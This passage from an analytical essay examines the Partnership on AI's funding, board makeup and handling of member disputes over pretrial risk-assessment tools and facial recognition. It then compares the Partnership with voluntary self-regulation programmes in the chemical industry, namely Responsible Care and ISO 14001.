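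The Partnership on AI's 2024 tax return allows a rough check over a longer period. The Partnership received $33.3 million in gifts between 2020 and 2024. To test whether a charity has broad public support, the American tax authorities add up the amounts that private donors each gave above a threshold, here about $700,000 over the five years. The excess came to $15.0 million. If ten donors had passed the threshold, for example, they would have given a total of about $22 million, or two-thirds of all gifts.

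### Can money without conditions still buy influence?

The Partnership classes its main corporate gifts as general support, which means they are not earmarked for a particular purpose. A company therefore cannot use them to pay for a study of accessibility software while refusing to pay for one of military contracts. The company also receives no goods or services in return, at least legally.

The rule is stricter for companies than for other donors. The Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* page describes a separate category of project funding, in which a funder works with the Partnership on a specific project with agreed outputs. A foundation can therefore have more direct say over a project than a company can through its annual gift. But the governance page applies the rule only to "primary" corporate funding, and does not make clear whether a company may also fund a specific project.

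The Partnership has also disclosed possible conflicts of interest in at least one of its studies. In the study's *Funding Disclosure*, it told readers that Apple gave it money and had an employee on its board when the study first came out. It added that it had funded the study entirely itself, and that corporate gifts are general support "to avoid the possibility of conflict". The disclosure helps readers look for signs of favouritism, but the claim about avoiding conflict goes too far, since a gift can influence the recipient without being tied to a project.

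Money without conditions can, in one respect, make the Partnership more dependent on a donor than earmarked money does. A company that dislikes the Partnership's direction can decline to renew its annual gift, which helps pay for general costs such as staff. Wages and salaries came to about $5.3 million in 2024, nearly two-thirds of all spending. Losing a foundation's project grant mainly hurts that project, but losing a company's general support may force the Partnership to cut staff who had nothing to do with the dispute.

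The threat from a single ordinary member is probably not very serious. Revenue rose by about $1.6 million in 2020 even though the Partnership had lost several corporate partners, and the largest donor that year supplied only 15% of gifts. The Partnership could have replaced most individual donors, or drawn on its savings until it did.

It would be much harder for the Partnership to lose all six founding companies together than to lose one. If each had been giving $400,000 a year, they would have supplied about a third of the gifts in 2020. They are competitors, so they would rarely have reason to leave over the same issue. A report that criticised one company's product might even please the others. But a campaign for strict legal liability for AI developers could threaten all of them. Company money is therefore more likely to limit the Partnership on questions where the companies share interests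 than on those where they disagree.

### Why equal numbers do not mean equal power

The bylaw on board seats balances companies against nonprofits, which is not the same as balancing them against civil society. The first six nonprofit directors, whom the Partnership announced in January 2017, show the difference:

- Carol Rose came from the ACLU.
- Eric Sears came from the MacArthur Foundation.
- Dario Amodei came from OpenAI.
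- Deirdre Mulligan and Subbarao Kambhampati were academics.
- Jason Furman was an economist who had advised President Obama.

Only Rose represented a civil society group. Amodei counted towards the nonprofit half of the board because OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory. It is now one of the largest AI companies. Academics and economists do not answer to a membership or a cause as a campaigning group does, though they may be willing to criticise technology companies.

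The board may not always have had equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. For 2018, ProPublica lists six directors who worked for the founding companies and only three from nonprofits (Rose, Sears and Furman). That list may be incomplete, since the one for 2019 leaves out Rose, who appears in both 2018 and 2020.

By 2020, the year Access Now left, the directors on the nonprofit side were Rose, Sears, Furman, the roboticist Ayanna Howard, and Angela Glover Blackwell, who founded the racial and economic equity group PolicyLink. Two of the five came from civil society groups. On its tax form, the Partnership on AI described all ten of its voting directors that year as independent. On that form, "independent" mainly means that a director has no significant pay from the organisation or business dealings with it, so a Microsoft employee can qualify.

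The board has grown since. The 2024 return from the Partnership on AI lists eighteen directors apart from the chief executive:

- **Founding companies:** Jerremy Holland (Apple), Rohit Prasad (Amazon), Joelle Pineau (Meta), Ben Coppin (DeepMind), Francesca Rossi (IBM) and Natasha Crampton (Microsoft)
- **Other companies:** Lama Nachman (Intel) and Prem Natarajan (Capital One)
- **Universities:** Vukosi Marivate (Pretoria), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown) and William Covington (Washington)
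- **Philanthropy:** Lori McGlinchey (Ford Foundation) and Martin Tisné (AI Collaborative)
- **Civil society groups and think tanks:** Esha Bhandari (ACLU) and Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution)
- **Others:** Jatin Aythora (BBC), Angela Kane (a former United Nations disarmament official) and Brittany Smith (a technology policy specialist)

Employees of founding companies have led the Partnership on AI's board for most or all of its existence. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is listed as chair in every return from 2017 to 2023, and Holland was chair in 2025. Sears, from the nonprofit side, was vice-chair throughout Horvitz's time as chair. In 2025 the Partnership added Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab to its board.

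The ACLU is the only prominent campaigning group on the 2024 list. Its director may find allies among the academics and foundation staff, but they have different employers and priorities. The companies compete with one another, but their directors share an interest in keeping the Partnership's demands modest, so they are more likely to vote together on the questions that matter most to civil society.

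If the board had equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, the company directors could vote together to block a nonprofit director's proposal, such as a procedure for expelling companies that break the tenets, unless another vote broke the tie. The nonprofit directors could block company proposals in the same way, which could protect civil society from some bad decisions. But deadlock favors companies that want to carry on as before, because groups that want them to change need the board to act.

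The board also controls admissions, which influences who will take part in the working groups and comment on drafts. There is no public record of the applications it has rejected, and it has admitted many critics of the industry, including the AI Now Institute. Directors may not edit a report, but the staff who write it work under the chief executive, who answers to the board and whose pay the board sets.

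The Partnership's conflict-of-interest policy does little to limit company influence over its work. According to the 2024 return, directors and senior staff must tell the board about any financial interest they have in a proposed transaction or arrangement. That rule would cover a director whose firm wanted to sell the Partnership office software, but it less clearly covers one whose employer would look bad if the Partnership studied a certain subject.

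Some evidence suggests that companies don't control the Partnership's work. The ACLU has had someone on the board for most of the Partnership's history, and it would have little reason to stay if it believed that companies controlled everything. The Partnership has also recommended practices that cost its funders money, such as letting outside researchers test a model before release. But companies can ignore these recommendations, so they had less reason to oppose them.

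### What research on industry influence adds

Academic work on industry funding makes the complaint more plausible. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that helped it cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. They argued that funding universities helps technology companies look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, influence what individual scientists study, and find sympathetic academics they can use. They also examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

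The first purpose, legitimation, fits the Partnership well. A company-backed process gains credibility when independent groups take part, whatever power they have in it, and a company can benefit from that credibility without changing any of the Partnership's reports. The third purpose is close to the worry about the Partnership's strategy, because a donor who influences which questions are studied has less need to influence the findings.

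But the comparison has limits, because widespread funding shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence researchers, not that the researchers changed their conclusions. The case against the tobacco companies was strong partly because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents, in which executives discussed what they wanted from the research. Nobody has published comparable documents about the Partnership. The Partnership also differs from a university in that its staff don't have tenure, which lets a professor keep her job after losing a grant.

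*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) sorts the ways AI companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms in five categories, and applies the scheme to 100 news articles. The scheme helps readers recognise forms of influence subtler than bribery or open lobbying, but using it to measure how common each form is depends on what journalists notice and report. A nonprofit board that quietly drops a topic from its strategy will seldom make the news, so a study of this kind would probably miss it.

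Neither study tested whether the Partnership changed its agenda or findings to please companies. Testing this would require records of the projects that staff proposed and the board turned down, along with successive drafts of the projects that went ahead. It would be strong evidence of capture if proposals that threatened the whole industry failed much more often than equally good proposals on other subjects. The Partnership could release these records without speakers' names and still preserve most of the confidentiality it values.

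Without them, outsiders have to rely on people who were there. The researcher Rodrigo Ochigame made the most specific allegation, that the Partnership weakened its advice on the algorithms courts use to decide who stays in jail.

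## What happened when members disagreed about jail algorithms and facial recognition?

The Partnership strongly criticised the software that helps American courts decide whom to jail before trial, though some members wanted it to go further. Members disagreed at least as sharply about facial recognition, but the Partnership only explained that technology and took no position on its use. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, while none of the big member companies sold jail software, so business interests may explain the difference.

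### Pretrial scores and California's Senate Bill 10

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Many courts set cash bail, which the defendant pays as a guarantee of returning to court, and people who cannot afford it stay in jail. A risk assessment tool offers another basis for the decision. Its developers study records of past defendants to see which characteristics, such as a long criminal history, were more common among those who missed a court date or were arrested again. The tool uses those patterns to give each new defendant a score, which usually corresponds to a category such as low, medium or high risk.

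California's Senate Bill 10, passed in 2018, was meant to replace cash bail with these tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained that every county would have to use one to assign a risk level to everyone the police arrested. People rated high-risk would stay in jail at least until arraignment, their first court appearance, and local courts would make their own rules for people rated medium-risk. The Judicial Council of California (2018), which makes rules for the state's courts, drafted two rules on how to use the scores and invited comments until 14 December.

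A risk assessment tool that learns from arrests will tend to exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, for example, although both groups use it at similar rates. Better data might reduce that problem, but it would not answer the objection that a court should not jail one person because of what other people with similar records did. Human Rights Watch's *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules* (2018) describes a man who misses a hearing because he is ill and comes to court the next day. A tool might score him the same as someone who fled the state.

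### Ochigame's account

Rodrigo Ochigame described the dispute in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame worked as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership, in a group led by the lab's director, Joichi Ito.

In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council about Senate Bill 10. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame was right that the Partnership was trying to influence the law, although answering a public body's invitation to comment is not lobbying in the usual sense.

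Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether and to reject the technical adjustments meant to make the tools fair. One colleague wrote in an email that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating its problems as technical ones that better data sets could solve. Another warned that the membership of MIT and the ACLU gave the Partnership legitimacy, and wrote that no nonprofit had any power in it.

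The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. The Media Lab stayed, but Ito privately agreed with some of their concerns. He complained to the investor David Siegel that "They water down stuff we try to say", referring to the lab's efforts to stop the use of algorithms that did not seem to work well, such as risk scores for bail.

According to Ochigame, the staff responded to the criticism by adding one sentence to the final text saying that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". It was modest, because the Judicial Council's draft already instructed courts not to detain anyone solely on a score unless a statute allowed it. But the sentence still had some substance, because Senate Bill 10 allowed such detention for high-risk people before arraignment.

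Ochigame took part in this dispute and was a committed critic. In the article, Ochigame disclosed having volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group in the coalition that opposed the tools. Someone with those views would probably have found any text short of outright rejection too weak. But Ochigame quoted emails from the time, which are better evidence than memories.

The emails do not show who weakened the text. Ito's "they" could mean the staff, the companies or other nonprofits, and Ochigame did not name a company that had asked for softer wording. Comparing the November draft with what the Partnership eventually published would help.

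### How far the 2019 report went

The Partnership's published advice was firmer than Ochigame's article suggests. The sentence that Ochigame called a concession appears almost word for word in the Partnership's 2019 press release *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*. There, the Partnership advised policymakers either to keep the tools out of decisions to jail people or to find a way to meet ten requirements. Ochigame mentioned the requirements but not the advice to consider avoiding the tools.

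The press release accompanied the Partnership's first research report, which set out the ten requirements in detail. Developers would have to measure and reduce bias, for example, and give a margin of error with each prediction. Outside researchers would need access to the design and the training data, and defendants would need enough information to challenge their scores. The Partnership believed no existing tool would meet properly set standards for all ten. Just meeting the first requirement, that the data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict, would take a major effort to collect new data.

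One tool sorted defendants into five levels. People at the top level had a 35% chance of missing court or being arrested again, but a judge might naturally assume the chance was at least 80%.

The Partnership also addressed the objection about justice in its report. It called detaining individuals based on data about others a "fundamental philosophical question" that courts should put at the forefront of the debate. It advised legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms as well as with existing practice, and it quoted a Human Rights Watch proposal that didn't use them. If the November draft treated the matter as a data problem, the final report was a considerable improvement.

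Still, the Partnership said that courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically. Its members could not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. The report therefore gave policymakers two options: stop using the tools for detention until developers had fixed the problems, or try to improve them. The Partnership had opposed jailing people with the tools then available, so VentureBeat overstated its position when it later wrote that the Partnership had "opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessments".

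Members writing on their own went further. Human Rights Watch called the tools "inherently flawed". EFF said that a score should never decide whether someone was detained, and that it should play no part in that decision for people in the medium bracket. But both also asked for technical changes. EFF demanded, among other things, margins of error, records of how each score was calculated and a ban on secret formulas, which resemble the Partnership's requirements. A request for better data or more transparency therefore does not by itself show that companies have influenced a text.

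People on opposite sides of the debate welcomed the report. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, a group of civil rights and research organisations had asked for substantial changes to the draft rules. Logan Koepke, an analyst at Upturn, praised the report in the Partnership's press release and said that, to Upturn's knowledge, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting its ten requirements. Four days later, Arnold Ventures, a leading promoter of pretrial tools, said in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) that it agreed with the report's principles. Both could support the report because Arnold Ventures could treat the requirements as a list of repairs and Koepke could treat them as a reason to stop using the tools.

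California ended up closer to the second reading. Opponents of Senate Bill 10 forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020, but the state's courts continued to use pretrial tools. The Judicial Council of California (2025) told legislators that these tools must be validated at least every three years, and that reports on them must cover their accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity. The council also opposed a bill that it said would take away the option of using them (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). These checks resemble the Partnership's requirement for regular audits, but there is no evidence that the Partnership brought them about.

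### Ochigame's three options

Ochigame's broader argument was about the kind of law that technology companies want. The article distinguishes three possibilities for a controversial technology:

1. no legal regulation, so that ethical principles and responsible practices remain voluntary;
2. moderate regulation that encourages or requires technical adjustments without seriously reducing profits;
3. restrictive regulation that limits or bans the use of the technology.

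Ochigame claimed that the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, and that company-backed talk of "ethical AI" serves this position. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias, notably in Washington state. Ochigame added that a big company may even prefer a mild law to none, because it can afford the specialists needed to comply and smaller competitors may not.

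This is a plausible account of what companies want, but it is harder to apply to the Partnership's report. A technical requirement counts as moderate only if companies can meet it at a reasonable cost. If California had made all ten requirements binding, courts would have had to stop using every tool then on the market, at least for some years. That law would have been restrictive, even though every requirement sounded technical. The same list fits the first option when it is voluntary advice, because a court could read it and change nothing.

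The three options also suggest why a company might care about jail software it does not sell. If legislators accept that some algorithms are unjust no matter how accurate they become, campaigners can make the same argument about facial recognition. A company might therefore prefer to discuss bias and accuracy in both cases. Ochigame did not show that any member company had reasoned this way about Senate Bill 10.

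### The facial recognition explainer

The companies on one side of the facial recognition dispute had products to protect. In January 2019, the ACLU and other groups pressed the biggest technology companies not to sell the technology to governments, according to Biometric Update's *Large coalition of groups calls on tech giants*. VentureBeat reported that the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF led or supported campaigns for bans. It described two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, as among the world's best-known sellers of facial recognition, though both paused sales to American police in June 2020.

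The Partnership held a series of workshops on facial recognition and published the results in *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* on 19 February 2020. Most of the paper explains how the technology works. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the system reports a possible match. A building's entry system may compare a visitor's face with one stored face, while a police system may compare a suspect's face with a whole database.

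People choose the threshold. If the police set it low, the system will suggest more innocent people, and if they set it high, it will miss more of the people they are looking for. The Partnership also warned that a similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. A police officer who did not know this might trust a high score far too much.

Policy recommendations were "out of the scope" of the paper, but it ended with questions for anyone considering such a system, which a city councillor could also use to argue against buying one. They included whether another method could do the job, whether the people in the database had consented, and who could search it.

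In the launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Access Now welcomed the paper as "an important contribution to the debate" but also called for red lines. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International said the meetings had been critical to her organisation's own analysis, and that a shared vocabulary was a "vital first step" towards regulation. When Access Now resigned eight months later, the Partnership still had no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition.

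There was a reasonable case for explaining the technology first. San Francisco had to amend its ban because it had accidentally made the iPhones it gave to city employees illegal, an episode the Partnership cited in a footnote. Better technical knowledge might have prevented the mistake, and supporters of bans have as much reason as anyone to want them drafted well.

A paper without recommendations can still help one side. Several cities had just banned facial recognition and others were considering bans, so an emphasis on how little lawmakers understood could encourage them to wait. The trade publication Biometric Update took roughly that message from the paper, under a headline blunter than anything the Partnership had written: *Lawmakers need schooling on face recognition, say subject-matter experts*.

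The Partnership did not count software that guesses a person's gender, race or age as facial recognition, because such software does not identify anyone. The distinction is technically sound, but if a city used this definition in a ban, the ban would not cover shop screens that guess customers' gender, which Access Now also considered harmful.

Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and that it would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". It tried instead to keep debates well informed and help its members talk to each other directly. That policy is sensible for an organisation with few staff and many possible subjects, but it does not fully explain the silence on facial recognition. The Partnership had already spent months on the subject, and its members included both leading sellers and leading critics of the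 technology. Few organisations were better placed to judge it, but the members did not agree.

In June 2021, after leaving the Partnership, Access Now joined Amnesty International (2021), Human Rights Watch and more than 170 other organisations in calling for an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

### How consensus weakens a text

A text can become weak without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose five members of a similar body are drafting advice on software that listens to call-centre workers and scores their mood. The most that each will accept is as follows:

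- A trade union will accept a complete ban.
- A privacy group will accept a rule that employers need each worker's consent and must have the software tested.
- A university will accept independent testing before use.
- A retailer that uses the software will accept a duty to tell workers about it.
- The company that sells it will accept a suggestion that employers "consider" telling workers.

If each member would rather have weak advice than none, but will refuse anything stronger than its own limit, a group that needs everyone to agree can only suggest that employers consider telling workers. With a majority vote, it could recommend independent testing, because the union, the privacy group and the university would all support that. If the seller refused any advice about use, the group might still agree on a clear explanation of how software measures a voice.

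The Partnership does not formally require members to endorse everything it publishes, so its staff can go further than the most reluctant member would accept. But they still have reason to avoid driving members away.

The jail report shows how a group can limit the damage from disagreement among its members. Members disagreed about whether the tools could ever be acceptable, and the Partnership reported the disagreement instead of removing the subject. It offered two courses of action and based the main recommendations on requirements that both sides could support. A similar paper on facial recognition might have presented the cases for a ban and for regulation, and listed which members supported each.

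The reluctant members were not necessarily companies. According to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI*, a news story about the jail report's release, the report had to balance the views of people who thought no tool could escape biased data with those of people who thought a tool could do better than biased judges. Many supporters of the tools wanted fewer people in jail. So sincere reformers may have been partly responsible for the watering down that Ito complained of.

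Compromise can also make a text more persuasive. Legislators already knew that prison abolitionists opposed risk scores, so they learned more when a group that included supporters of the tools concluded that none was ready for use in decisions to jail people.

### Does the Partnership speak firmly only where its members have little to sell?

Ochigame thought the concession on jail software came easily because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold it, as the market was too small and the subject too controversial. Ochigame noted that facial recognition had a much larger market, and that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in it. Ochigame made this contrast two months before the explainer came out, so it was not simply invented afterwards to fit both cases.

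The two cases fit the hypothesis, but they also differ in other ways. The experts the Partnership consulted largely agreed that existing jail tools were not ready, while its members were openly split on facial recognition. Alice Xiang, the researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that it had chosen criminal justice because fairness was especially important in decisions about people's liberty. That is a good reason to study jail software but a less convincing one for staying neutral on facial recognition, since a false match can also lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

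In March 2020, the US Attorney General, William Barr, told federal prisons to consider a risk score called PATTERN when choosing which prisoners to send home during the pandemic. Three researchers at the Partnership on AI, Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, responded with a paper titled *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (2020). An earlier version of the tool had put 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men in the lowest risk category, according to the Partnership's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

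The paper was firm, but it was also about criminal justice and a government's use of a tool, so it is hardly an independent test. More than three weeks before the Partnership's paper, the ACLU and other groups had already asked prisons not to rely on PATTERN (ACLU, *Coalition letter on the use of the PATTERN risk assessment*, 2020).

In its 2019 recommendations on visas, the Partnership on AI urged governments to make it easier for AI researchers to cross borders. Large technology companies had a strong interest in the subject because they hire researchers from all over the world, but the advice would help them. A more accurate hypothesis may therefore be that the Partnership speaks firmly where its large members have little to lose.

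The Partnership's silence on market power fits this account. Lyons told VentureBeat in October 2020 that it had produced no research on how AI helps concentrate power in technology companies and had formed no steering committee on the subject. A week earlier, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. The Partnership did have a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely, but that subject is less threatening to companies than whether the government should break them up.

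The Partnership's 2023 guidance on large general-purpose models is the best counterexample to the claim that it avoids its members' main products. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all competing to build such models and had a large commercial stake in them. The Partnership still advised outside testing before release, which could delay their releases and cost them money.

The 2023 guidance is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the Partnership avoids asking large members to give up a profitable product. A company could follow the advice on outside testing and still release its model, perhaps a few weeks later, whereas a ban on facial recognition would have ended some sales. Refuting the narrower claim would require a case in which the Partnership told its largest members to stop selling a profitable product, and neither the explainer nor the 2023 guidance did that.

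## Did the Partnership change what companies did, and do voluntary programmes work in other industries?

Companies take part in the Partnership's work, and some report on their own practices, but the Partnership has not publicly shown that it made any of them change. Researchers have studied older voluntary programmes much more closely, especially those meant to reduce pollution, and their findings are mixed. The findings give little reason to expect much from a programme without outside checks or penalties, and outside checks have not always helped.

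### What would count as proof?

Showing that the Partnership changed a company's behaviour requires identifying the company, the practice that changed and a reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. The last of these is the hardest to establish. A company that starts labelling AI-generated video a month after the Partnership recommends it may be following the advice, preparing for a new law or copying a competitor. An internal memo citing the recommendation would help to identify the cause, as would a comparison with similar companies outside the Partnership. If those companies started labelling at the same time, the advice probably made little difference.

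A company can send engineers to workshops and publish accounts of its practices for years without changing a product. Such participation and reporting are easy to mistake for change.

### The Partnership's own evidence

When Lyons defended the Partnership to VentureBeat in October 2020, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had joined a challenge it oversaw to detect deepfakes, which are convincing faked videos. This only shows that the two companies took part. Facebook hardly needed persuading, since it had announced the challenge itself the year before. It also had its own reason to want better detection software, because people post faked videos on its social network.

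Lyons's other example was the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency, which she thought had "really influenced how [the companies] thought about and internally addressed" these problems. That sounds more like change, but she would not name the companies, so nobody could ask them whether they agreed. Some may have wanted confidentiality, but a single company willing to be named would have given outsiders a way to check her claim.

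Rebecca Finlay, who succeeded Lyons as acting executive director, wrote the opening letter of the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*. In the published excerpt, she highlighted successes in "consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration". Those are real achievements for an organisation whose members disagreed so sharply, but members can agree without changing how they behave.

The eighteen case studies on synthetic media are better evidence, but not all of them came from companies. The last three were by Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. The organisations were also writing about themselves, and those with good results to report were probably the most willing to take part. To show change, a study would have to describe what the organisation did before it supported the framework, in enough detail for outsiders to check, and rule out other causes. Google,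 for example, has to consider regulators and advertisers when it decides how to label AI-generated content, whatever the Partnership recommends.

In 2025 the Partnership on AI also published *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report on how providers of large general-purpose models document the effects of those models after release, and the difficulties they face in doing so. A single report can only describe what companies are doing at the time. It could become a useful measurement if the Partnership repeated it every year with the same questions and compared its partners with Anthropic and xAI, which are not on its list. A handful of companies would be too few for firm conclusions, but readers could see whether partners had changed their practices before the others.

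The Partnership points out that a report from NIST, the American government's standards institute, cited this work. Officials who read the Partnership's research may eventually influence companies, but that would be different from the Partnership persuading its members directly.

The Partnership may still have influenced companies in ways that outsiders would not hear about. For example, an engineer who attended a workshop may have asked a better question at a design meeting. But Lyons's argument for more time was reasonable in 2020 and is much weaker five years later. The 2025 annual report summarises the case studies and the progress report but does not name a company that changed a practice because of them.

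### The pauses in facial recognition sales

A much clearer change came in June 2020, when Amazon and Microsoft, two founders of the Partnership, announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. They gave up some sales, which is more than the Partnership usually asks of companies in its guidance.

The timing suggests that the Partnership was not the main cause. The companies made their announcements during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which VentureBeat called the largest protests in American history. Selling surveillance tools to the police had suddenly become embarrassing. The ACLU's campaign and the first city bans had already pressured the companies for about a year. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary pause would make a stricter law less likely.

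The timing does not prove that the protests caused the pauses, but there is even less evidence that the Partnership did. Its paper on facial recognition had made no recommendations for the companies to follow. Its workshops might have made some employees more sympathetic to the critics, but those employees could have read the same criticisms in the ACLU's public letters. An email in which a manager at Amazon or Microsoft cited the workshops would be a good reason to reconsider the Partnership's role.

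If the Partnership's civil society members helped bring about the pauses, they did so mostly through public campaigns, which they could have run without joining.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The Partnership's record contains too little evidence to show whether voluntary bodies like it can work. The American chemical industry offers a better test, because the law requires plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

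In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry, which gives companies a reason to act together.

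The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

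Companies in Responsible Care assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Even so, members of Responsible Care had more obligations than members of the Partnership do.

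The best-known test of the programme is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper in the Academy of Management Journal by the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox. They suggested that members might shame the worst polluters in private meetings, absorb new values and teach one another better methods. But they also suggested that heavy polluters might join to hide behind the programme's good name and adopt the codes only on paper.

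King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The rest served as the comparison group.

To measure pollution fairly, King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. Each chemical's weight was one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action under American law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10/1 + 5,000/5,000, or 11.

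Large plants usually release more than small ones, and some branches of the industry are much dirtier than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much they would expect a plant of a given size to release:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

Size depends on the number of employees, and the values of a, b and c differ for each branch and year. A plant's score was positive if it released more than expected and negative if it released less. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. A company had improved if its score fell from one year to the next, and its score stayed the same if it only kept pace with similar companies.

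Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same branches, and in the simpler statistical models they also improved more slowly. King and Lenox then used a stricter model that compares each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. In that model, the difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, the model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and most did neither. The evidence that membership made companies worse is therefore fairly weak. The finding that members improved no faster than non-members is firmer.

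Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period. Without non-members for comparison, the trade association could have presented this drop as a success for Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped clean up the industry by drawing attention to the companies outside it, without changing its own members. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

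Responsible Care's codes covered more than emissions, and there is some evidence that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants in its early years. This is plausible because an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people living nearby.

### What happened when the chemical industry added auditors?

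Replying to the criticism in 2002, the chemical industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every company in Responsible Care had to obtain certification from an outside body. King's research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise", according to a government report he cited in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

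Later research was less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, a period that includes several years before and after the new rule. They compared emissions at members' plants with those at plants outside the programme, adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

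Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, asked the same question about accidents, using data on 1,136 plants over the same years. They compared the change among members with the change among non-members. If accidents fell by two per hundred plants in both groups after 2005, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. They found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

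These two studies are unusually relevant to the Partnership's critics, many of whom want outside audits. They show what happened when an existing voluntary programme added auditors, rather than comparing two programmes that differed in many ways. The studies could still have missed a small benefit, since serious accidents are rare and emissions vary a lot from year to year. What the auditors examined also matters, because an auditor who certifies a management system may confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether the waste went down.

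### Why did ISO 14001 do better?

Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, have been more encouraging. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a body of national standards institutes, issued it in 1996. To obtain a certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way to correct problems. The plant may audit itself, but ISO strongly encourages outside audits. Setting up the system and paying for the first outside audit could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per plant.

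A plant can still keep its ISO 14001 certificate without polluting less. It faces a new audit every year, but there seems to be no penalty for falling short of the standard. A sceptic would expect much the same result as for Responsible Care.

Yet Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), concluded that certification reduced the time a plant spent breaking air pollution rules by about 25 days a year. They studied 3,709 American plants subject to those rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each plant was in violation. Because certified plants might already have differed from the others, they adjusted the comparison for how likely each plant was to join, which they estimated from its size, past violations, inspections and other characteristics.

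That figure depends heavily on the adjustment. In Potoski and Prakash's averages, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from the model's prediction that certified plants would have done considerably worse without the standard. This is possible, because plants with middling records were more likely to join than those with perfect ones. Still, the finding that certification improved compliance is more believable than the exact size of the estimate.

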